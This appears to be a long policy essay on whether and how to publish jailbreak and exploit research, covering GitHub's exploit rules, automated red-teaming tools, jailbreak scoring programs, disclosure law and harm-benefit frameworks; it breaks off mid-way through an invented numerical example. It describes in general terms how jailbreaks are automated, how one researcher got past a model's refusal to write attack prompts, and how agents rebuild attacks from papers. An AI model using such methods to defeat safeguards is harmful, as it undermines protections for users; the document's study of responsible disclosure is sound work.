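In March 2021, GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, removed a file that fell between a written account and a working tool. Nguyen Jang, a security researcher, had posted a proof of concept for one of the serious flaws Microsoft had just disclosed in Exchange, its email server software. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, and Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub* cited reports that hackers had broken into at least 30,000 servers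 in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide. The Register described the 169-line file as "something short of an actual functioning exploit".

Some researchers accused GitHub of tolerating such code when it targeted other companies' products. Tavis Ormandy, a Google security researcher quoted in Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*, regretted that nobody can share tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Marcus Hutchins, of the security company Kryptos Logic, defended the removal. He said GitHub had also taken down code aimed at other companies' products, and doubted Microsoft had played any part. Tenable complained in *GitHub's Role in and Responsibility to the Security Community* that defenders lost the chance to analyse the code while attackers carried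 on. Tenable sells products for finding vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in access to such code.

Both sides had a point. Microsoft was still reporting attacks on unpatched servers, and even an incomplete program could have saved a new attacker time. But the groups already breaking into servers had their own methods, so the removal mattered most to people who did not yet have a working method, including defenders as well as would-be imitators.

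That April, GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) opened a draft of new rules to public comment. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced the resulting rules in June, and The Hacker News' *GitHub Updates Policy to Remove Exploit* (2021) attributed the change to criticism of the removal. The rules explicitly permit dual-use material, which can be used both to protect and to harm, and GitHub assumes that people who post it mean well. The rules forbid using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical damage, for instance by delivering malware from it.

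GitHub may restrict a dual-use project in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an attack that uses the site to distribute the code. It usually does this by requiring visitors to log in, and removes material only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and the project's owner can appeal.

These rules restrict material based on how people use it and make no distinction between a description and a tool. A complete exploit can therefore stay up as long as nobody is using it to launch attacks from the site. The Exchange file would probably have stayed up under that test, unless attackers were fetching it from GitHub as they broke in. GitHub does consider the form of a release in one provision, which treats npm, a registry from which programmers install ready-made packages, as a place for running code and not for research. This implies that code acceptable as a file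 to study may be unacceptable as a package that installs with a single command.

A rule based on use suits a hosting site better than it suits a researcher. GitHub can put a project behind a login after abuse begins, but a researcher can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the researcher has to judge the likely use before releasing the tool.

### What defenders need automation for

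Forbidding anything automated would stop much of the work that improves safeguards, however a statute defined a prohibited tool, even though it would be simpler to allow only written accounts of AI manipulation.

Much of that work depends on repetition, because models don't respond consistently. Suppose an attack succeeds once in fifty tries on average, and each try is independent. A tester who makes twenty attempts by hand has about a two in three chance of never seeing it succeed. With three hundred automated attempts, the chance of missing it falls below one in four hundred. A developer who could test only by hand would probably conclude that the safeguard held, even though a malicious user with a script would easily find the weakness.

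Comparing defences also requires automation, since each defence has to face the same attacks under the same conditions. Yin and colleagues tested their defence on thirteen sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless ones. It cut the average success rate of the attacks from 23.7 to 3.3 per cent, while wrongly blocking 1.9 per cent of the harmless requests. Against one set of hand-written prompts, the success rate fell only from 42.8 to 24.9 per cent. When they repeated the tests with a different underlying model, the defence stopped attacks almost as well but blocked more than twice as many harmless requests. They would have found none of this by testing a handful of examples by hand. Yin and colleagues admit that a clear account of where a defence fails may also help future attackers.

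Developers also change their models and filters often, and a change that repairs one weakness may reopen another. Software engineers guard against this with regression checks, rerunning old tests after every change. For a language model, the old tests include attacks that once succeeded. A person could repeat a few of them by hand, but not hundreds after each update.

For these reasons companies openly release tools that attack models. Microsoft publishes PyRIT, a framework for automated red-teaming, which Owiredu-Ashley built on for his tests. Nvidia maintains garak, a scanner that tries a library of known attacks on a model and reports which ones worked. Many organisations that deploy chatbots could not write such tools themselves. An outright ban would also mainly restrict people who obey it, because a capable attacker could write a private tool.

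This case for automation doesn't justify every release. A regression check needs only attacks that the developer already knows, and a comparison needs a fixed set that every team uses. Testing a repair against unseen variants requires a program that invents new attacks, but a developer can run one privately. Outside researchers also need such a program to check the developer's claims, which is the best argument for sharing these programs beyond AI companies. That argument supports giving those researchers access more clearly than it supports a public download.

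### Scoring programs

Automated testing also needs a program that checks whether each answer shows that the attack worked. This program does not need to send prompts to the model under test, so a rule against attack tools would probably not cover it.

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scoring methods often count a fluent but useless answer as a success. The researchers collected 154 answers in which models had responded to a harmful request with deliberate errors instead of refusing. Five existing methods marked between 57 and 96 per cent of these answers as successful jailbreaks. The researchers' own program, which checks each step against web sources and then checks the steps' order, marked 42 per cent as successful. They didn't verify the answers individually, so some may have been correct.

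Errors of this size can distort a comparison of defences. Wu and colleagues rescored samples of answers that four public datasets listed as successes. Their program rejected between 22 and 51 per cent of the samples from three datasets, and none from the fourth. If a model still answers under a defence but its answers are worthless, a poor scoring program may rate the defence as useless. Wu and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, in which a test of correctness would understate the failure when a model answers a request so dangerous that it should have refused outright.

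An attacker could use the same scoring program. Someone who asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions may be unable to tell whether the answer is right, and testing it can be slow, expensive or fatal. A jailbreak prompt does not give them the skill to judge the answer, but a reliable scoring program would remove the need for it. The program could also show the user of an attack generator which attempts to build on. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that more precise feedback could help adversaries refine their attacks, but judge that the defensive benefits outweigh this risk. They recommend access controls for production systems, though they published their own code.

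Based on the reported figures, the danger looks limited for now, because an attacker who trusted the program would accept many wrong answers. But researchers are trying to reduce those errors, and each improvement will make the program more useful to both attackers and defenders.

### Why some researchers withhold their prompts

Researchers have begun to explain why they release some of the materials that accompany their studies and withhold others. Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, ran fifteen automated conversations with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the attack succeeded in four. He named the successful approaches only in general terms that earlier papers had already used. He withheld the exact prompts because he thought precise wording could give misusers practical help they would not otherwise have, without a comparable benefit to research. He also withheld the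 descriptions of two of the five harmful objectives. Researchers who want to repeat the work can ask him for the withheld material.

Yet he released the testing framework, including the model he had trained to write attacks, and described it as dual use. He therefore withheld four prompts that developers could have blocked fairly easily, but published a generator that can keep producing new ones. The release is partly defensible because his results show that the attacking model was not very good. It sometimes refused to attack, and in longer trial conversations it drifted into thanking and complimenting its opponent. He presents the framework as a way to measure such problems, which other testers may share. Still, his reason for withholding the prompts would apply more strongly to a generator that worked well.

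*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, has a stricter policy that would keep exact prompts, reusable templates, automation code and detailed settings from the public. One reason is the risk of misuse. Another is that developers who know a test's questions can tune their models to pass without making them safer, so even developers would receive only an explanation of how the safeguard failed and which protection was affected. Authorised auditors could examine the full evidence under controlled conditions, and timestamped submissions would preserve researchers' credit for their findings. The policy suits a benchmark, which has to stay valid for the next model, better than it suits a newly discovered jailbreak, which a developer may be unable to reproduce from an explanation alone.

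Another approach is to release the defence but withhold the attack. *Whetstones* (2026), a study that pits malware against a program designed to detect it, makes the detector fully public but gives only an outline of the malware and statistics about its behaviour. The justification is that evading the detector is supposed to take a lot of effort, even for somebody who has read its code, whereas misusing finished malware takes little. The drawback is that other teams can't test their own detectors against the same malware, so they have to rely more on the reported results.

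*Blind Compliance* (2026) makes the opposite choice and reproduces the text of a jailbreak. The paper relates jailbreaking to research on coercive control, a pattern of domination in abusive relationships, and the authors concluded that they could not make this argument without the text. They also reasoned that hobbyists already shared the jailbreak freely but it had received little study elsewhere, so publishing it was more likely to help security researchers than to spread it. The first reason is stronger, because readers can't check a close analysis of words they can't see. The claim that the jailbreak was already available is more credible than usual because its creator had publicly taken credit for it. Even so, a paper can bring a text that is familiar in one community to new readers.

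### When a description is enough

Withholding code protects people only if turning a description into an attack takes skill or time. AI systems are reducing both, and the first evidence came from conventional software. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports an early experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of a set of only fifteen publicly disclosed flaws, while GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. Without the public descriptions, the agent's success rate fell to 7 per cent, so its success depended mostly on the written accounts.

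Later work used much larger sets of flaws. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) tested AI agents on 617 real flaws. Starting from public descriptions, the agents produced working proofs of concept for 83 per cent of the flaws in one collection and 54 per cent in another. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* cites a comparison of five ways of asking a model to write a Metasploit script from the description of a flaw. If models do this reliably, Metasploit's users will no longer have to wait for a person to write each script. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) studies how much detail a model needs by varying the public information it receives, from a short description to official advisories and related material on GitHub.

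Jailbreaks can be turned into tools in the same way. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn thirty published attacks into running code in about half an hour each. The agents built eight of them from the paper's text alone, though access to the original code still improved results.

An author who publishes only a description can therefore no longer assume that leaving out the code will stop unskilled people from using the attack. If the text explains the method completely, withholding the code may do little more than briefly delay a copy and make it less effective, so the important decision is how much the text explains. This is awkward for academics, because the details a reviewer needs to repeat an experiment also let an AI agent rebuild the attack. An author who wants to withhold a working method has to check the methods section and appendices as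 well as the code.

Describing the class of weakness without the working details is safer. An AI agent can't copy details that the text leaves out, but it may be able to search for them. The survey that reports the GPT-4 experiment also describes teams of agents that exploited flaws nobody had published. A hint about where to look helps someone who can run such a team more than it helped a person searching alone.

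A commercial model may still refuse to help build an attack. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85 per cent of requests to write attack prompts. He got around this by training a model whose weights he could download. Many casual users would not manage that, but a determined attacker might. Code that runs may also fail against the current version of a model, because the developer may have responded to the attack since the paper appeared.

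Researchers still have reasons to withhold attack code that a model can write. A ready-made tool will reach people who would not bother to build one, and a short delay helps a developer who is about to deploy a repair. Defenders can also use AI agents to rebuild an attack from a paper, so many of them need the author's code less than they once did. Releasing it may do less additional harm than before, but it also brings less additional benefit, so an author has to weigh the two again.

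The timing of reports to developers also changes. An author could once expect some time to pass between a paper and a program that automated the attack, and so treat the release of code as the dangerous moment, the jump in Schneier's graph. If an AI agent can write the program within an hour, any embargo has to cover the description as well as the code.

An embargo cannot help with older papers, which described attacks in detail when rebuilding them took expertise and patience. Nobody can withdraw those descriptions, but developers can use the same kind of agents to rebuild the old attacks and run them against their current models.

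## Where the law separates publishing from supplying tools

Unlike GitHub, which can wait for abuse before it acts, legislators have to define an offence before anybody commits it, so they need a test for which tools to prohibit. Depending on the statute, the test may concern the supplier's intent or the tool's design, effect or audience. Lawmakers chose these tests with conventional software in mind, and a collection of jailbreak prompts can meet one test but not another.

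### The Budapest Convention

The main international treaty on computer crime, the Budapest Convention of 2001, obliges its parties to criminalize certain acts. Article 6, which covers tools, sets two conditions for the offence (Council of Europe, *Convention on Cybercrime*, 2025, the current edition with official commentary). The item must be a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into systems, intercepting data, or damaging data or systems. The person who makes or distributes it must also intend somebody to use it for one of those crimes.

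According to the commentary, the drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise. They rejected covering only devices designed exclusively for crime, because they thought prosecutors could rarely prove that. They also rejected covering every device and relying on the supplier's intent alone. They expected "primarily" to exclude most dual-use devices. Since a prosecutor must prove both the device's design and the supplier's intent, a researcher who publishes an attack program purely to help defenders should fall outside Article 6, even if the program has no peaceful use.

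Article 6 also excludes items made for other purposes, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Authorisation is only an example, which matters to outside researchers because AI companies have not authorised most of them. National laws may be stricter, however. Under the commentary, compiling links to prohibited devices also counts as making them available, so a survey that links to attack tools could meet the first condition, though it would be unlikely to meet the second. The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime, which states began signing in October 2025, uses much the same test.

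### British belief and German purpose

Britain's version, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, omits the condition about design. Under the current text, *Computer misuse offences*, it is a crime to make or supply any article intending it to be used for certain offences under the Act, such as unauthorised access, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" for them. An article includes any program or electronic data, so a file of prompts would count. The maximum sentence is two years. An amendment in force since May 2015 extended the section to people who obtain a tool intending to use it themselves (Better Regulation, *Obtaining articles for purposes relating to computer misuse*, 2015).

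Researchers have complained about the word "likely" since Parliament debated the section. Anyone who publishes a popular testing tool online can be nearly certain that someone will misuse it, and the Act does not specify whether that is enough. The Crown Prosecution Service advises prosecutors to consider whether the developer made the tool primarily for crime and whether it has a wide legitimate use. This restores much of the Convention's test, but only as guidance, which prosecutors can change without Parliament's approval.

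The wording also gives academics a reason not to be frank about the risk of misuse. Owiredu-Ashley called his testing framework dual use, and Yin and colleagues admitted that their results might help attackers. Neither statement amounts to a belief that misuse is likely, but an author who wrote that it was likely would create evidence of the belief that section 3A punishes.

Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code, in force since 2007, instead punishes anyone who prepares certain computer offences by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. Security researchers objected that a program has no purpose apart from its user's, and the hacker group Phenoelit took its tools offline. The computer magazine TecChannel reported the government's own information security agency to prosecutors for offering a password cracker, but they declined to pursue the case.

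In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed three complaints against the section as inadmissible, but its reasons gave researchers much of what they wanted. The judges held that the section covers a program only if its developer meant it for crime, even if the program is suitable for crime. That intention must show outwardly, for instance in the program's design or in how the developer advertises it. They added that a professional who uses real malware to test a client's system with the client's consent is not preparing an offence. This test is clearer than the British one, but it is least useful when a tool's author is unknown, as is the case with many jailbreaks.

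### Export controls and vulnerability disclosure

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods among about forty states. In December 2013, after reports that companies were selling spyware to repressive governments, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software that is designed to evade monitoring or defeat protective measures, and that also extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls cover the systems that generate, deliver or command intrusion software and the technology (in export law, the technical know-how) needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

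Researchers objected most to the control on technology, because a detailed explanation of a flaw can count as technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed a strict version in 2015, security companies warned that they might need a licence to send a bug report to a foreign vendor, or to discuss one with their own foreign employees. That autumn HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. The department abandoned its draft and went back to negotiate with the other members.

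In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or for responding to a cyber incident. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. The exemption therefore depends on who receives the information and why. A researcher can send full technical details to the vendor abroad, but would need some other ground for sending them to a foreign customer who wants to break into telephones.

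Wassenaar also exempts technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Export law may therefore restrict a private transfer to one foreign client while permitting the same material on a public website. That makes sense if the aim is to stop companies from secretly arming governments, but a cautious researcher with a universal jailbreak would do nearly the reverse. Most jailbreaks probably fall outside these controls anyway, since a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a question does not obviously extract data or run external instructions as the definition requires. A program that plants prompt injections to steal people's email comes much closer to meeting that definition.

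### Code and talks in court

American lawyers approached the problem through the First Amendment. In 1999 Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs. Eight film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed with him that computer code is speech, because programmers communicate through it. But it upheld an order that barred him from posting the program or linking to it, though not from writing about it, because the order targeted what the program did on a computer rather than any idea it expressed.

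The judges contrasted code with a blueprint or a recipe, which does nothing until a person understands it and decides to act on it. A jailbreak prompt fits neither category neatly. It consists of ordinary sentences, but a person can paste it into a chatbot without understanding why it works, so a court that followed *Corley* closely might treat it like code. The contrast is also weaker for written descriptions than it was in 2001, because an AI agent can now turn some papers into working programs. Extending the court's reasoning to those papers could restrict much science writing, and *Corley* gives little support for doing so.

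A talk received more protection in *MBTA v. Anderson* (2008). Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found ways to forge Boston's transit fare cards and were due to present their findings at the DEF CON conference. The transit authority sued two days before the talk, arguing among other things that the students had given it too little time to repair the flaws. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which punishes people who transmit programs that damage computers. A judge granted a temporary order on 9 August, and the students did not give the talk.

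Ten days later another judge let the order lapse. He thought the transit authority was unlikely to show that speaking to an audience counts as transmitting a program to a computer, so he did not need to settle the constitutional question. By then the order had failed to keep the slides from the public, because the conference had already distributed them and the authority had attached them to its complaint, which the court put on its public website. The ruling is only one trial judge's view at an early stage of a case, but other judges could easily apply its distinction between speaking to people and transmitting a program to a computer.

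Courts in Europe have considered other factors, including the value of the research and how the researchers got their information. In July 2008 the chip manufacturer NXP asked a Dutch court to stop researchers at Radboud University from publishing an article on the chip family used in the Boston cards. The court refused, citing freedom of expression and the importance of scientific results in a democracy. Flavio Garcia, who co-wrote that article, was later involved in an English case, the 2013 lawsuit that kept a paper out of USENIX Security. Volkswagen persuaded a judge to block publication of his work on electronic locks that prevent thieves from starting a car. The judge accepted that the public had an interest in the research, but the team had worked out the secret algorithm from software of doubtful origin, and he thought publication would help car thieves. The paper was eventually published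 with one sentence removed. A jailbreak researcher who relied on leaked company documents could face the same difficulty, whatever the paper's purpose.

### Breaking a lock and supplying the pick

One provision of the DMCA forbids people to get around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and others forbid them to supply tools for doing so. A tool is prohibited if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has only limited commercial use apart from that, or if the supplier markets it for circumvention. The supplier's good motives are not a general defence.

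Every three years the US Copyright Office recommends exemptions for particular groups, and good-faith security researchers have had one since 2016. The exemptions cover only the act of breaking a protection, so a researcher may be allowed to break one in order to study it, yet could commit an offence or face a civil claim by giving colleagues the program they need to repeat the work. The statute's separate exception for security testing covers some tools, but it requires the system owner's permission.

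It is unclear whether the DMCA applies to AI research. The law bans circumventing measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon is not obviously one. In the 2024 round of exemption requests, petitioners asked for an exemption for research on bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI, because researchers feared that getting past a safeguard might count as circumvention. The Justice Department supported protecting this research. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was valuable but refused the exemption in October 2024. It found that the obstacles in the record, such as closed accounts and limits on use, came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption would not have removed them. The current exemptions last until October 2027.

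### Applying the tests to a jailbreak dataset

Suppose the imagined university team wants to publish several hundred prompts from its study. The statutes on hacking tools would apply only if the team expected people to commit computer offences with the prompts. Prompt injections that extract a victim's files probably meet that condition. Persuading a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter is much less clearly unauthorised access, because the company invited the user to type into it. The fraud is a different crime, and a prosecutor would have to rely on the general law about helping others to commit crimes.

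A test of intent would clear the team and convict a criminal who sold the same file, but it would not help the team decide what to release. The British test of belief is more useful because it makes the supplier think about the recipients, although it also rewards suppliers who avoid thinking too hard about them.

The test of design works poorly here because the result depends on whether a court examines a single prompt, which is designed to defeat a safeguard, or the whole dataset, which is designed to measure one. The German court's demand for outward signs would help somewhat. It would distinguish a dataset with documentation, version numbers and harmless control requests, which looks like a test, from one that its seller advertises on a fraud forum. But anyone can copy the prompts without the documentation.

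A test of effect, based on what a prompt can do, would track the danger most closely. It would separate prompts that still defeat models in current use from prompts that developers have blocked, and prompts that enable serious harm from those that produce an insult. Somebody would have to repeat the measurements as models change, which suits a research group or an auditor better than a criminal court. Because this test can't distinguish a defender's copy from an attacker's, the team also needs a test of audience, under which working prompts go to developers and auditors and expired ones go to everybody. Together, the two tests sort the dataset better than any statute described here, but if a legislature wrote them into criminal law, researchers would have to guess whether a prompt still worked on the day they posted it.

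### Terms of service and promises not to sue

A company's terms of service are a more immediate obstacle to AI researchers than criminal law. OpenAI's terms have forbidden users to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy has forbidden jailbreaking without the company's prior authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the American hacking law narrowly enough that breaking such terms is unlikely to be a crime by itself. The company can still sue for breach of contract or, more easily, close the account. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was documenting how readily its image generator reproduced frames from films.

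*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who test the companies' models in good faith and follow accepted disclosure practice. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend those people's accounts. Because companies might favour friendly researchers, the paper suggests letting universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. It also suggests a way to appeal against suspensions. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

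The technical promise is hard to keep because a filter checks only prompts, and a researcher's prompts look like a criminal's. Registering researchers in advance solves this for people with an institution behind them, but does less for the hobbyists who find many jailbreaks. Letting everybody appeal helps more people, but only after the company has interrupted the study.

Companies have made some progress towards the legal promise. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing as authorised and waives conflicting terms of service. The promise covers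 only systems the company controls, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on several firms' models needs a promise from each firm. Some programmes also bind testers to confidentiality.

Protection from the state is less complete. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the federal hacking law. A later administration can withdraw that policy, and it covers research into security flaws rather than into harmful answers in general.

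Britain is still preparing a statute. According to evidence submitted to the UK Parliament, the Computer Misuse Act in effect criminalises much of what vulnerability researchers do. The government said on 3 December 2025 that it was considering a statutory defence for researchers, according to *Latest News*, a page from the CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that lobbies for one. In February 2026 the opposition's Ben Spencer proposed a compulsory review of the need for such a defence, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records. In the King's Speech in May, the government promised to update the Act, and DLA Piper's *UK* (2026) notes that the same package would give the police new powers. A CyberUp Campaign page available in July still described the bill as forthcoming.

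The planned defence may be very narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published that May, cites sources briefed on the plan who said it would protect only people who scan internet-connected systems, and only British nationals with a professional accreditation that about 300 people hold. They would have to do the work themselves and stop as soon as they found a flaw. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, so the bill may differ. Officials reportedly feared that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover, but critics told The Record that countries with less restrictive laws had reported no such trouble.

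These terms would be nearly useless for studying jailbreaks. A tester who has to stop at the first success can't measure how often an attack works, and nobody had settled whether a researcher who used an AI agent would count as testing personally. A defence limited to scanning would also leave section 3A unchanged, so it would not help someone accused of supplying a tool.

Belgium and Portugal already protect unauthorised security testing by statute, on conditions. Both laws concern flaws in computer systems, and neither refers to jailbreaks. Portugal's law, changed in December 2025, requires researchers to report a flaw promptly, do no more than they need to find it, and seek no profit beyond their normal pay. Belgium's law protects people who report to the affected organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, but they may not publish the flaw without the centre's consent. Belgian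 researchers therefore give up the threat of publication in exchange for the freedom to test, and Schneier thought that threat made vendors act.

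## How the harm and benefit of publication are weighed

A researcher who is legally free to publish an attack still has to judge whether publication would prevent more harm than it causes. Shevlane and Dafoe built the most detailed framework for that judgement in their paper on the GPT-2 dispute. They took the offence-defence balance from international relations, where scholars ask whether a technology such as the machine gun favours the attacker or the defender, and applied it to pieces of knowledge.

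The framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out accidents and the wider benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore treat its result as one input to a decision, and accept that a paper may be worth publishing even if it does some net harm to security.

### What attackers gain

For attackers, the framework starts with whether they would have the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from one another, and sharing can let hundreds use one attacker's discovery. If a hobbyist found a jailbreak in an afternoon, others will probably find it too, but one that took a specialist team several months may stay unknown for a long time.

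Attackers might also get the knowledge from a different research group. Scientists often argue that withholding a result is pointless because a rival will publish it within weeks, or that their paper adds little to what is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments from the decision, because if every group reasons this way, every group publishes, and each can truthfully say that its own paper made hardly any difference. They tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This advice is sensible for researchers who might follow a common norm, but it has less force when the rival is an anonymous forum user who would ignore one.

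The next factor is whether attackers can use the published research. They have to find it and understand it, and it has to contain enough of what an attack requires. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers directly. For example, they can learn how to evade a detector from its design.

These factors imply that publication helps people of moderate ability most, because the least capable can't apply the knowledge and the most capable could have discovered it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the Goldilocks zone, and its width depends on what the researcher releases. An insight that only a few scientists could have had is useful even to very capable attackers, while exploit code that anyone can run extends the zone down to people with almost no skill. A single release can therefore help several groups, since its central idea helps strong attackers, its code helps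 weaker ones, and its model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

AI agents can now turn some papers into working attacks, so a detailed description can help attackers with less skill than they would have needed in 2020, when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote.

### What defenders gain

Defenders might also have had the knowledge without the publication. A paper may give them a technical insight or only alert them to a danger. An alert is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters, but it's redundant when the misuse is obvious. Every AI company already knows that people jailbreak chatbots, so another paper showing only this alerts nobody, but a paper showing that a newly announced safeguard fails may alert many customers.

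The benefit then depends on how many more people will work on a solution and whether a good one exists. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is fundamental to the system or whether a superficial change would remove it. They also ask whether defenders can detect an attack, whether detection would be enough to stop or deter it, and whether the attack is powerful enough to overwhelm any defence.

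A fix protects only the people it reaches. When a model runs on a company's own servers, a fix for a jailbreak can reach its users easily, whereas a fix for the flaw in master-key locks is harder to distribute. It is less certain that a complete fix for a jailbreak exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. But the fix may be partial, so a researcher has to estimate how much of the underlying weakness it will remove.

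The more harm a flaw could cause, the more its disclosure matters, whether disclosure helps or hurts. Disclosing a flaw in Facebook, for example, has a larger effect than disclosing the same flaw in a small website. Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to compare several forms of release instead of choosing between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A team can help defenders more than attackers by preparing protective tools and publishing those first.

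### Why software may be the wrong precedent

Almost every factor favors disclosing software flaws. They are quick to patch. They are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers will probably discover many of them without help, and secrecy protects less than it seems to. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with nuclear engineering, where publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped governments build bombs but not defend against them.

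Their doubts about AI begin with social habits, such as recognising people by their voices, which nobody can patch. They also doubt that detection will make up for this. When the Grover team filtered its model's fake articles through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector that works in the laboratory may also be impractical elsewhere. For example, a company might have to monitor everybody's calls to catch a faked voice.

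Shevlane and Dafoe's other reason is about who would have found the knowledge without publication. The defenders are often large technology companies with plenty of AI researchers, so they are the most likely to discover it themselves. A hostile state might match them, but most wrongdoers can't. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since less capable ones may learn a great deal from a paper even if a state learns nothing from it.

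These reasons apply unevenly to jailbreaks. The argument about social habits mostly doesn't apply. A developer can study its model from the inside and an outsider usually can't, which seems to strengthen the argument about who knows what. But the developer may not have looked for a particular weakness, or may have found it and done nothing. Publication then gives the developer a reason to act, even if it already knew everything published.

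### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) classifies the ways true information can do harm. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from idea hazards, which come from general ideas that a competent person can develop without the details. His example of an idea hazard is the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction. He adds that demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to repeat it. Redacting the exact prompts of a jailbreak removes a data hazard, but an explanation of why the safeguard failed is still an idea hazard.

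An attention hazard can exist even when the idea and the data are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through many options for the promising ones, and pointing to an especially effective one saves them that search. Bostrom observes that the better defenders identify their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. This weakens the defence that a jailbreak was "already out there". A prompt buried among thousands of failed ones on a forum becomes more dangerous when a respected laboratory reports that it works.

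Bostrom uses the term template hazard for the risk that people will imitate an example, often without meaning to. A case study that narrates how a fraudster organised a scheme around a chatbot could create this hazard even if it quotes no prompts. An enemy hazard arises when an opponent becomes stronger by obtaining information. Bostrom's main example is military research, in which a country may invent a weapon and later face it in battle. Research on attacks against AI systems carries the same risk on a smaller scale.

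Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire because an adversary infers that the idea must be valuable. When the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, it became a bestseller. A short, plain note on what a paper withholds is therefore safer than a dramatic announcement that the finding is too dangerous to print. Bostrom does not try to measure how common or serious these hazards are, so his categories help an author notice a risk but not weigh it against the benefits of publishing.

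### How the US government decides

American agencies face a related choice when they discover a software flaw that they could use themselves. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the government developed in 2008 and 2009 and described publicly in November 2017, a board drawn from several agencies decides whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. The criteria include how widely the affected product is used, how much people rely on it and how severe an attack would be. The board weighs these against the value of using the flaw on adversaries.

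The decision also depends on whether someone else will find the same flaw. If a rival already has it, a government that keeps it secret leaves its own country's computers exposed for little gain. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of real flaws and exploits, notes that officials can hardly make a well-informed decision about stockpiling flaws without data on how often others find the same ones.

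Academics don't run espionage operations, so they don't have an intelligence agency's reason to keep a flaw secret. They can still borrow the criteria the US government uses to decide whether to disclose a flaw, and perhaps its procedure, which lets an agency with an interest in the flaw argue against the proposed decision and contest the vote. A research team deciding whether to publish seldom includes anyone who represents the likely victims. Critics of the US process say it has no risk ratings and gives the National Security Agency special treatment.

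### A worked example with invented numbers

The factors become clearer with numbers, although all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the university team has to choose between publishing a description of its jailbreak and publishing a tool that carries it out. A simple model of the harm that a release adds is

Cost = N(1 − c)uh

Here N is the number of would-be attackers and c is the share of them who could already carry out the attack, so N(1 − c) is the number who can't yet do it. The chance that the release makes one of these people succeed is u. The harm of one success is h, which is part of what official severity scales try to grade. The harm that the release prevents is

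Benefit = HF

H is the total harm expected without publication, and F is the share of it that publication prevents by prompting fixes and precautions.

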